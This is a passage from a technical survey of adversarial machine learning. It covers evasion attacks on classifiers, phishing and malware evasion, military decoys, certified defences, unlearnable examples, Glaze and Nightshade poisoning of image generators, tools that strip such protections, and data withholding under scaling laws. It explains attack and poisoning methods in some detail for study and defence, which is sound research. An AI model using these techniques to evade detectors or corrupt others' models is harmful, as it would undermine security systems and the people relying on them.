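The damage grows with the number of inputs $n$ when the additional inputs add to the sum of the absolute weights. If an engineer doubles an image's resolution and the model spreads its old weights over four times as many pixels, that sum stays the same, and so does the damage.

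Neural networks aren't linear, but over short distances they often behave almost as if they were, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x'=x+e\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. Either attack is far simpler than optimizing poison, because the model's parameters are fixed and the attacker doesn't have to work out how training would respond. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues even found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and that work on several network designs. (Artists can make similar changes to pictures before posting them, but their aim is to interfere with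 training.)

In the toy model, the attack succeeds even though the classifier has learned nothing false. The 10,000 faint inputs do predict the class, so a learner that tries to be accurate will use them. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers are vulnerable for the same reason, because they rely on features that predict the label well but that people don't perceive. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a trained network took them for another class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered images much better than chance, so the alterations must have contained features that predict the class. This is strong evidence that such features exist and are useful, though it doesn't show that every adversarial example depends on them. Vassilev and colleagues call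 the account a possible explanation.

### From numbers back to files and objects

We have assumed so far that the attacker can set each number in $x$ freely. This is nearly true for an uploaded photograph, but a malware scanner calculates $x$ from a program, and there may be no program that produces the numbers the attacker wants. Researchers distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the programs, web pages or objects.

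Suppose that, according to the gradient, a criminal should change a malicious phone app's "can send text messages" feature from 1 to 0 and add 0.4 of an image file. The first change might remove the function that earns the criminal money, and the second is impossible. Adding things is usually safer than removing them, but it has side effects. If the criminal copies in a photo viewer from a harmless app, the viewer may need permission to read the phone's storage, which would change another feature, perhaps in the wrong direction. These restrictions make evasion harder but don't prevent it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Pierazzi and colleagues formalized attacks that modify the program itself and used them to make feasible evasive Android malware.

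Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti write in *Multi-SpacePhish* that evaluations based on feature-space attacks are "of questionable value". An experiment exaggerates the danger if no working file could produce its altered inputs. It understates the danger if it permits only small changes in feature space, because packing a program takes little effort and can change almost all of its features.

Physical objects have restrictions of their own. A sticker on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers can prepare for this by simulating many views $t$ and choosing the change $\delta$ that does best on average:

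$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

### Attacking a model through a surrogate

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which most attackers don't have. They can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the confidence scores. If the model returns only a label, they can search for the point where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

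The attacker can also train a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples for it, and send those to the target. The linear case shows why this can work even when the surrogate is a poor copy. In the toy model, suppose 80% of the surrogate's weights have the right sign. Then 8,000 of the shifts lower the target's score and 2,000 raise it, for a net fall of 120. The target now recognises 42% of class A, down from 84%. If only 60% of the signs are right, the score falls by 40 and the target still recognises 73%. The attacker could make up the difference with larger shifts, but people would be more likely to notice them.

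Inputs that mislead a surrogate model tend to mislead the target too, because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who used a surrogate to evade a commercial email filter, but they class this as a demonstration, not an attack in the wild.

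### What phishers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals get past machine-learning systems with methods much simpler than optimization. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that they could attribute to adversarial examples. They then studied pages from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary, the detector was uncertain about 4,600 pages, and the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and nothing suggested that they had used optimization.

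The hundred pages don't amount to a rate of 2%. Apruzzese and colleagues reported in their conference slides that there were about 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers looked closely at only a small subset of the rest.

The way the pages were selected is also a problem. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which compares each page with the genuine pages of well-known brands and calculates its confidence that the page is an imitation. It treats high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as harmless, and sends the rest to human analysts. A well-optimized adversarial page would probably get a low score and never reach the analysts, so a study of uncertain pages would miss the most successful attacks of that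 kind. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove that real attackers never compute gradients, but they have much better evidence that crude methods are often enough.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, but a criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

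A phishing page must fool people after it has fooled the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots of genuine and phishing pages to 470 people. Participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of real pages that had evaded a commercial detector. For pages that the researchers had altered themselves to evade their own detector, the result depended on the alteration:

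| Phishing page | Share of responses that recognised it (%) |
|---|---|
| Not altered to evade a detector | 51 |
| Real evasive pages | 63 |
| Typing errors added | 85 |
| Images added to the footer, password made visible, or background image added | 50–56 |

Typing errors lost the attacker most of the potential victims, while the three visual changes lost almost none. The result for the real pages is harder to interpret, because nobody had the same pages without the evasive changes, and the people who made them may just have been careless. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so people who aren't expecting phishing would probably do worse. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants, and found that some evasive pages deceived most of them, including IT experts, while most participants easily spotted others.

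Fraudsters use low-tech methods against face recognition too. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities for benefit agencies in several US states, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get forged driving licences accepted as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

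### Military camouflage and decoys

Armed forces use image recognition to find targets, so their opponents have a reason to evade it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, examines attacks meant to hide objects from the US Department of Defense's systems. It concludes that such attacks are less dangerous than academic research implies. Many require knowledge of the model that an enemy is unlikely to have, or changes to objects that would be impractical in the field. Older methods that don't involve adversarial examples are often cheaper and more effective. The report also recommends combining different sensors, since a pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera may not hide its heat.

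In November 2025, Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* reported that the Chinese military was training to mislead an enemy's AI. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side put out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed its fire at the decoys. Firing gave away its positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The military's newspaper has described a doctrine of attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. The military's methods include coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another on radar, in infrared and to the eye. Chinese companies advertise camouflage that works against all three kinds of detection, as well as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

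This partly supports RAND's assessment, because decoys and camouflage are cheap, traditional methods of the kind RAND expected an enemy to prefer. Nor do the decoys contradict RAND's conclusion, which was about hiding real objects, since a decoy makes a system report something that isn't there. But the Chinese products weaken the case for combining sensors as a remedy if camouflage can deceive several sensors at once, which is uncertain. Defense One's evidence is an account of one exercise, published doctrine and sellers' claims, with no measured error rates for any model. The exercise also doesn't show that AI made the deception easier, since decoy guns can fool human observers too.

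### Training for the worst case

A learner can prepare for evasion by training on the worst input that an attacker could make from each example. If $C(x)$ is the set of changed versions of $x$ that the attacker could produce, the learner solves

$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ell\big(f_w(x'),y\big).$$

Globerson and Roweis proposed a version for deleted features in 2006, in which $C(x)$ contains every version of $x$ with up to a fixed number of features set to zero. Suppose a spam message scores 5 because one word contributes 4 and four others contribute 0.25 each. If the spammer disguises the strongest word, the score falls to 1. If the filter instead gave each of the five words a weight of 1, the message would still score 4. Training against deletion therefore spreads the weight over more features. It doesn't directly address good words, because the spammer adds them rather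 than deleting anything.

Adversarial training lets $C(x)$ contain every version in which each input has moved by at most $e$. For a linear model with labels $y=\pm1$, the worst case reduces the margin to

$$y\,s(x)-e\sum_i|w_i|,$$

so the learner has to justify each weight by more than the attacker can take away. In the toy model, no input can do this. Each averages only 0.01 in the direction of its class, and the attacker can move it by 0.02. Suppose the images also contain one obvious feature that is right 75% of the time and too large for the attacker to reverse. An adversarially trained model would use only that feature and be 75% accurate with or without an attack. An ordinary model that relied on the faint inputs would be 84% accurate normally and 16% accurate under attack.

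Vassilev and colleagues confirm that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data in practice. It also needs roughly eleven times as much computation if the learner takes ten gradient steps to find the worst version of each example. The protection is specific to the changes in $C(x)$. Training against small shifts favours a few strong features, which could make the model more vulnerable to someone who deletes one of them. A blurred or cropped logo on a phishing page may also be far outside a limit that allows only slight changes to each pixel.

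### Randomized smoothing and formal proofs

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing the attack. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p$ under the noise, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

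can alter the result. Length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. The attack on the toy model has length $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it, even though each input changes by only 0.02. At the same $p$, covering it would take a $\sigma$ of 1.56, and noise that strong often hides what the classifier needs. The defender also has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

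The method works with any classifier and with large image collections such as ImageNet, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification uses logical or geometric calculations to prove that a network's answer can't change within a given region. It avoids the random sampling but requires too much computation for very large networks and doesn't support every operation they use.

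### Defences that only hide the gradient

Many published defences have turned out to be much weaker than they first appeared. A common flaw is obfuscated gradients, where a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without correcting the model's mistakes. The term does not refer to hiding features in an input.

A defender might round every pixel to one of a few values before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack fails. But a slightly larger change can push many pixels over a rounding threshold and change the classification. The attacker can find such a change by keeping the rounding when computing the model's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe how this technique defeated several defences. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting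 adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences by designing an attack for each. Passing a test with standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

Practical systems have protections besides a robust model. The Facebook spam detector that Apruzzese and colleagues describe has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The detector doesn't respond immediately, so attackers may not learn which of their messages triggered the response. This delay would seriously hinder the search for good words, since even the quick version took about 3,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek considered giving attackers randomly wrong answers instead, but a spammer can overcome this by sending each test several times, and the filter would make more mistakes on everyone else's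 mail.

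## Altering data so that models cannot learn from it

A photographer who expects a company to scrape her pictures can alter each one slightly before posting it, so that it looks the same to people but a model trained on the altered pictures does badly on ordinary ones. This is a form of availability poisoning, but the photographer owns the data, can alter every picture in it, and mainly wants to make it useless to the scraper.

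### Noise that gives the label away

Ideally, the owner would solve the two-level problem of availability poisoning, but that is expensive. Hanxun Huang and colleagues, in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), replaced it with an easier problem in which both levels push the same way:

$$\min_{w}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$th image and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner trains a surrogate model for a few steps, adjusts every $\delta_i$ to lower the surrogate's loss, and repeats. Evasion instead holds the model fixed and looks for a change that raises the loss.

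Adding noise that lowers the loss can obstruct learning because the gradient usually shrinks along with the loss. If the model can predict the label from the noise alone, it soon predicts every training label correctly. The gradient is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach the model what a cat looks like.

In the toy image model from the discussion of evasion, each of the 10,000 inputs averages only 0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B. Suppose the owner picks a random pattern of plus and minus signs, multiplies it by 0.1, adds it to every class A image and subtracts it from every class B image. This changes each input by a tenth of its normal variation, but by ten times the size of its class average. A linear model fitted to the altered images by least squares gives each input a weight proportional to 0.01 plus or minus 0.1. It classifies altered images almost perfectly,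 but it is right on only 54% of unaltered images, which lack the pattern, compared with 84% for a model trained on unaltered images. The weights still reflect the real difference between the classes, but their much larger response to the pattern adds enough random variation to mostly hide that difference.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, built a method on this idea. They train a linear classifier $f_{\text{lin}}$ on the clean images and then look for a $\delta$ that minimizes

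$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x-\delta),u\big).$$

The first term makes the label predictable from the perturbation alone. In the second, $D$ measures how far the linear classifier's output for the altered image is from $u$, a uniform guess over all the labels. Minimizing $D$ hides the image's own content from the classifier. The owner publishes $x-\delta$. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way classified 12.77% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.11% after training on clean images and 10% by guessing. Computing the perturbations took 41 seconds, while Huang and colleagues' method took 27 minutes.

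Liu and colleagues also added perturbations from the training images to randomly chosen test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, whatever the image showed. This is good evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

They also argue that unlearnable examples work in general by making networks behave more like linear models. They measure linearity by how much accuracy a network loses under the fast gradient sign method. When half the training images were altered, shifting each pixel by 2 reduced accuracy to 22.13%, compared with 38.23% for a network trained on clean images alone. All eight methods they tested made networks more vulnerable. The measure is indirect, though, because a network that predicts labels from tiny perturbations should be easy to mislead with them whether or not it is linear. Networks trained on data altered by one of the other methods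 classified images according to the transplanted perturbations only 18% of the time, so a simple link between perturbation and label can't explain every method.

Fowl and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) that perturbations computed to mislead a trained model can also work as training poison, so the alterations don't have to lower the loss. A cat picture can keep the label "cat" while carrying faint features that a network associates with dogs. A new network then learns that those features mean "cat", which is wrong on clean pictures. In a face recognition test where only some people altered their photographs, this method reduced the model's accuracy on those people to 8%, half the accuracy under Huang and colleagues' method.

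### When some of the data is clean

Scraped collections rarely contain only altered pictures. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures of altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|
| All clean | 95.12 |
| All altered by an earlier method | 20.50 |
| Clean half only | 91.16 |
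| Clean half, plus half altered by an earlier method | 92.51 |
| Clean half, plus half altered by their method | 69.68 |

The earlier method still removed about two thirds of the images' value for training, even though accuracy rose from 20.50% to 92.51%. The learner would have reached 91.16% without the altered images, so they added only 1.35 points, compared with the 3.96 they would have added unaltered. The method therefore works fairly well for an owner who only wants her pictures to be useless to a scraper, but poorly if she wants the scraper's model to fail.

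The toy model explains the difference. If only half the images carry the pattern, it doesn't reliably predict the class, so the least-squares fit gives it little weight. With enough examples, accuracy on clean images recovers from 54% to just under 84%.

Liu and colleagues give an explanation for neural networks in terms of gradients. They found that the average gradient on altered images was nearly at right angles to the average gradient on clean ones. Let $\alpha$ be the altered share of the data, $\eta$ the step size and $L_c$ the loss on the clean images. If the gradients are exactly at right angles, one small training step changes the clean loss by about

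$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2 .$$

The altered images slow down learning from the clean ones but don't misdirect it. In experiments, a model trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in altered form made a negligible difference.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for most data owners. A woman who doesn't want a face recogniser to identify her doesn't care how well it identifies everyone else. Liu and colleagues found that altering a single class lowered accuracy mainly on that class, so altering her own pictures can work even if nobody else alters theirs. It works much less well if the scraper also has unaltered pictures of her, such as old holiday photographs or ones her friends posted.

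Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own method does seem to damage the model. A model trained on the clean half of the data plus their altered images did 21 points worse than one trained on the clean half alone. Only the method's inventors have reported this result. If it holds up, anyone who could identify the altered images would get a better model by discarding them.

### What learners can do to altered images

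The simplest countermeasure is ordinary image processing. The table shows Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures for models trained on CIFAR-10 images that the learner first processed. The first row uses only the standard random crops and flips. SEP, a 2022 method, computes its perturbations from several saved states of a network.

| Processing | Unaltered images (%) | Huang and colleagues (%) | SEP (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) |
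|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 91.45 | 24.82 | 8.94 | 12.87 |
| Grayscale | 88.84 | 89.15 | 9.61 | 17.01 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.99 | 25.75 | 12.18 | 35.26 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 87.87 | 55.12 | 83.08 | 50.87 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 83.90 | 80.94 | 82.43 | 76.71 |

Converting the images to greyscale undid Huang and colleagues' protection. SEP survived that but failed under moderate JPEG compression, and at the lowest quality the learner recovered most of its accuracy against all three methods. The learner doesn't have to know which method the owner used, because it can try several treatments and keep the one that does best on a small clean test set.

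JPEG compression works partly because it discards fine detail. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods depend mainly on such detail, and that a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, substantially undermines them. To counter this, *FUSE* removes a random band of detail at each step while computing the perturbation, so that the remaining bands have to carry the effect.

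Adversarial training also works well, but it takes more computation. A model trained on Liu and colleagues' altered images, against pixel shifts of up to 4, reached 83.36% accuracy, compared with 86.41% for the same training on clean images. With seven gradient steps per example, this needed roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

An easier option for many learners is to start from a pretrained model. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on altered images. With Huang and colleagues' noise, a ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 84.10% with clean images. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it reached 55.53% against 55.73%, so the noise gave practically no protection. A pretrained network already computes features that describe objects, and connecting those features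 to the labels can be as easy as learning the noise. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

Freezing the early layers of a pretrained network also helps the learner. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a method whose altered images gave only 12.41% accuracy when the learner froze the last two of a network's four pretrained blocks. Freezing the first two instead raised accuracy to 79.27%. They attribute this to the early layers responding to the structure of natural images and filtering out much of the noise.

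Owners can also design perturbations that work against pretrained models. Li and colleagues' method, BAIT, gives each class its own perturbation. For example, it adds the dog perturbation to pictures of cats and adjusts it until a pretrained surrogate classifies them as dogs. A perturbation strong enough to override the content of a cat picture is also a shortcut that a model is very likely to learn when it appears on pictures of dogs. BAIT reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100.

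### Faces and certificates

Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph, crops it out and resizes it to a fixed size, even when nobody is trying to defeat a protection. Oh, Park and Lee (2026) simulated this in *Unlearnable Faces* with faces pasted onto background scenes. A model trained on unprotected pictures of 25 people identified 72.8% of new photographs, where guessing gives 4%. Huang and colleagues' noise, spread over the whole picture, lowered this only to 70.1%. Confining the noise to the face lowered it to 37.0%, because cropping no longer removed most of the noise. Resizing still smoothed much of it away.

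Oh and colleagues included a model of the cropping and resizing when they computed their own perturbation. The share of the perturbation's energy in frequencies that survive resizing rose from 33% to 93%, and the recogniser's accuracy fell to 6.8%. If a website had first compressed the picture as a JPEG of quality 85, accuracy was 20.8%. A more serious limitation is that the threat model assumes the scraper trains a recogniser from scratch. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a company whose recogniser was already trained on other people's faces would be harder to stop.

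Some methods come with a proof, but it doesn't cover every learner. In *Provably Unlearnable Examples*, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on test accuracy by adding random noise to a model's parameters. The bound covers models whose parameters are close to those the owner examined, and a learner that starts from a different pretrained model may end up with parameters too far from these for the bound to apply.

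Zhang, Sun and colleagues alter images to raise the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs fit more than one label. They estimate it from how close images of different classes lie to each other in feature space, and prove that their search for alterations never lowers the estimate. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. This estimate applies to the altered images, but the data's owner cares about accuracy on clean ones. An error of 24.53% would still allow about 75% accuracy, while a network trained only on the altered images scored 28.12% on the clean test set. Most of the measured protection therefore comes from something the proof doesn't cover. Adversarial training brought accuracy back up to 74.5%.

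### Glaze and Nightshade

Illustrators have a different problem. Someone can fine-tune an image generator such as Stable Diffusion on a few of an artist's pictures and then produce new ones in her style. Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, tries to prevent this by making her pictures resemble another style in feature space. The tool picks a style very different from hers and uses existing software to make a copy $x_T$ of her picture $x$ in that style. It then looks for a change that solves

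$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_T)\|^2\quad\text{subject to a limit on the visible difference,}$$

where $\phi$ is an image encoder, the part of a generator that compresses pictures into the numbers it trains on. This is feature collision again. A charcoal drawing still looks like charcoal to a person, but its features lie close to those of, say, an oil painting, and the generator learns to associate the artist's name with oils.

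The developers of Glaze surveyed more than 1,000 artists and judged the tool partly by the artists' ratings and partly by an automatic measure of style. They reported that Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% against the countermeasures they tried.

Nightshade, which the same group presented in 2024, applies the method to subjects instead of styles and is meant to damage the model. It shifts the features of a picture captioned "dog" towards those of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The effect spread to related words, and attacks on enough different words damaged the model's output in general.

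So few pictures can be enough because, as with false facts in text, the poison competes only with genuine material on the same subject. But the team continued training an existing model on a limited amount of new data. A developer who trains on billions of pictures has far more genuine pictures of dogs, so the figure of 100 is more plausible for rare subjects than for common ones.

### Removing the protection

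Both tools can fail if someone cleans the pictures before training a model on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools against simple methods that anyone can download. One method adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a program that turns a small or poor image into a larger, sharper one. The noise masks the protective pattern, and the upscaler replaces it with plausible detail. People who compared the resulting imitations judged that mimics could get around every protection in the study.

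LightShed, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a network to predict the protective perturbation in a picture. Because the protection tools are public, a learner can run them on ordinary pictures to make as many training pairs of protected and unprotected versions as it needs. If the network predicts almost no perturbation, the picture is probably clean. Otherwise, the learner subtracts the predicted perturbation and trains its model on the resulting picture. Foerster and colleagues reported that LightShed detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and that the approach also worked on Glaze.

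The Chicago group responded to Hönig and colleagues with a new version of Glaze designed to resist the upscaling attack. They concede on their website that Glaze isn't a permanent solution and that a future algorithm may overcome it. They say Nightshade is meant to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until licensing becomes a realistic alternative, not to break models.

These attacks aren't surprising given how researchers test protections. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that most evaluations use an opponent who adapts weakly or not at all. The survey classes the evaluations of both Glaze and Nightshade as non-adaptive, although the Glaze team did test some countermeasures.

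### Published pictures cannot be updated

A new version of Glaze protects only the pictures that artists process with it. Copies that a scraper already holds keep the old protection.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied LowKey and Fawkes, two tools that move a face's features towards those of a different identity. People had downloaded Fawkes, an earlier tool from the Chicago group, more than 500,000 times. The paper's central argument is that a user alters a photograph once, before posting it, and the alteration then has to mislead every model that anyone trains on it afterwards. The learner needs to succeed only once, and can keep the photograph and try again whenever a better method appears.

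When a spam filter learns to recognise "pr1ze", the spammer can change the next message. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that protected photographs allow no such arms race, because their owner can't change copies that have already been collected.

The chance that a protection still works therefore falls over time. If a method that defeats it has a 20% chance of appearing each year, the protection has a 33% chance of surviving five years and an 11% chance of surviving ten. The 20% rate is hypothetical, but with any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero.

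Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that an "oblivious" learner, one that takes no special measures against poisoned pictures, could wait for general advances in computer vision to nullify the protection. Pretraining has had a similar effect on unlearnable examples. Developers use pretrained models because they need less data and computation, but these models can also learn despite much of the older noise. BAIT may protect pictures that people post from now on, but it doesn't protect a photograph posted in 2021 with Huang and colleagues' noise.

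The argument is strongest for information that stays valuable. A face changes slowly, and an illustrator may work in one style for decades, so a scraper loses little by waiting. It is weaker for pictures whose value fades quickly. The argument also matters less for Nightshade, which succeeds if it damages a model before anyone finds a countermeasure, although the developer can then go back to an earlier version.

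### Protection that only raises costs

The timing argument refutes the claim that altered pictures are permanently safe, but not the developers' more modest claim that the alterations make unauthorized training more expensive. Liu and colleagues similarly call it a practical victory if a learner has to use adversarial training and still recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

Whether altering data deters a learner by raising the cost of training depends on the countermeasure. Adversarial training makes every training run about eight times as expensive. Converting pictures to grayscale or compressing them costs almost nothing, and starting from a pretrained model usually saves money. A learner will choose the cheapest method that works, so the cost of adversarial training deters only learners who have no cheaper option.

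A removal tool like LightShed costs a lot to train but little to run on each picture. Suppose that training costs \$10,000 and running it costs a tenth of a cent per picture. A company with 10 million protected pictures would pay \$20,000, or 0.2 cents per picture, which is probably too little to make it consider licensing them instead. Someone who wants to imitate one illustrator from 30 pictures would never pay \$10,000, but wouldn't need to if a free upscaler defeats the protection or somebody publishes a trained remover. The protection therefore most hinders people who don't know about the countermeasures or don't bother to use them. They may be a large share of casual mimics, though nobody seems to have counted them.

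A good detector could also help the artists. A developer who can recognise protected pictures can clean them or leave them out, and leaving them out is simpler and avoids the risk that some poison remains. If the pictures are a small part of the collection, the developer loses little by dropping them, and an artist who only wanted to keep her work out of the model gets what she wanted. The developer is less likely to drop her pictures if it wants her work in particular.

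Both Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and Hönig and colleagues warn that an imperfect protection can give people a false sense of security. An illustrator who has to show her work online to find clients loses little by running it through Glaze first, which takes some processing time and leaves faint marks on the picture. But someone who posts family photographs only because Fawkes seems to make it safe could end up worse off than without the tool.

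## Withholding training data from a learner

An illustrator who doesn't trust Glaze can keep her next pictures off the web or block the programs that collect them. Scrapers can't undo this protection by cleaning the pictures, as they might with Glaze, because they never receive them. How much the learner loses depends on what else it has to train on, but it usually loses very little when a single contributor withholds their work.

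### Choosing what to remove

As before, let $S$ be the full training set, $V$ a set of clean validation examples, and $w^{*}$ the parameters that training produces. Someone who controls the examples in $C$ and can withhold at most $k$ of them does the most damage by choosing the set $R$ that solves

$$\max_{R\subseteq C,\;|R|\le k}\;L\big(V,\,w^{*}(S\setminus R)\big).$$

This is the two-level problem of availability poisoning, except that the attacker can only subtract. Trying every choice is hopeless, since there are about $2.6\times 10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 examples out of 1,000. The shortcut that helps to improve a planted example works here too. If training has a single well-behaved minimum, removing an example $z$ changes the validation loss by about

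$$\nabla_w L(V,w^{*})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w\ell(z,w^{*}),$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The attacker can rank examples by this number, but the ranking can miss groups that teach the same thing, because removing any one of them changes little.

Few people who withhold data make such calculations. Their removals are mostly either uniform, taking the same share of every kind of example, or selective, taking one kind. If the toy spam filter loses half of its 200 messages evenly, "prize" still occurs in 20 of 50 spam messages and one of 50 legitimate ones. The word's score falls from 13.7 to 10.5, and the filter still junks a message containing it. Removing just the 40 spam messages that contain the word, a fifth of the data, was enough to let such a message through.

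### Losing a share of everything

For language models, scaling laws give an estimate of what uniform removal costs. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it in 2022 to design a model called Chinchilla. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, it is

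$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. If the learner loses a share $r$ of its data, the third term grows by a factor of $(1-r)^{-b}$. Hoffmann and colleagues published a value of 0.28 for $b$, so losing 10% of the data raises that term by 3% and losing half raises it by 21%.

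The published exponent is probably too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula, getting an exponent of 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. Rounding explains a little of the difference, because the unrounded original value was 0.2849. The main cause, which one of Chinchilla's lead authors has confirmed, was that the original fitting program stopped too early. The new fit also implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla's developers used, whereas the old fit implied about 70.

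The exponent also varies with the data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer collections of training runs and got exponents from 0.24 to 0.36. The table shows how much the data-dependent term would rise under each estimate.

| Estimate of $b$ | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (Videau and colleagues, lowest) | 2.6% | 18% | 74% |
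| 0.28 (Chinchilla, as published) | 3.0% | 21% | 91% |
| 0.36 (Videau and colleagues, highest) | 3.9% | 28% | 129% |
| 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 3.9% | 29% | 132% |

These increases are in only one term of the loss. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives a total loss of 1.97, of which the data-dependent term is only 0.075. Losing half the data would raise the total by about 1.1%, and losing a tenth would raise it by about 0.15%. These percentages understate the effect because most of the total loss is unavoidable. Losing half the data would raise the part that a developer can reduce by 14%.

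Videau and colleagues object to the formula itself. It treats model size and data as independent, and they found that it makes its largest errors when one is very small relative to the other, which includes models starved of data. They propose

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}+E$$

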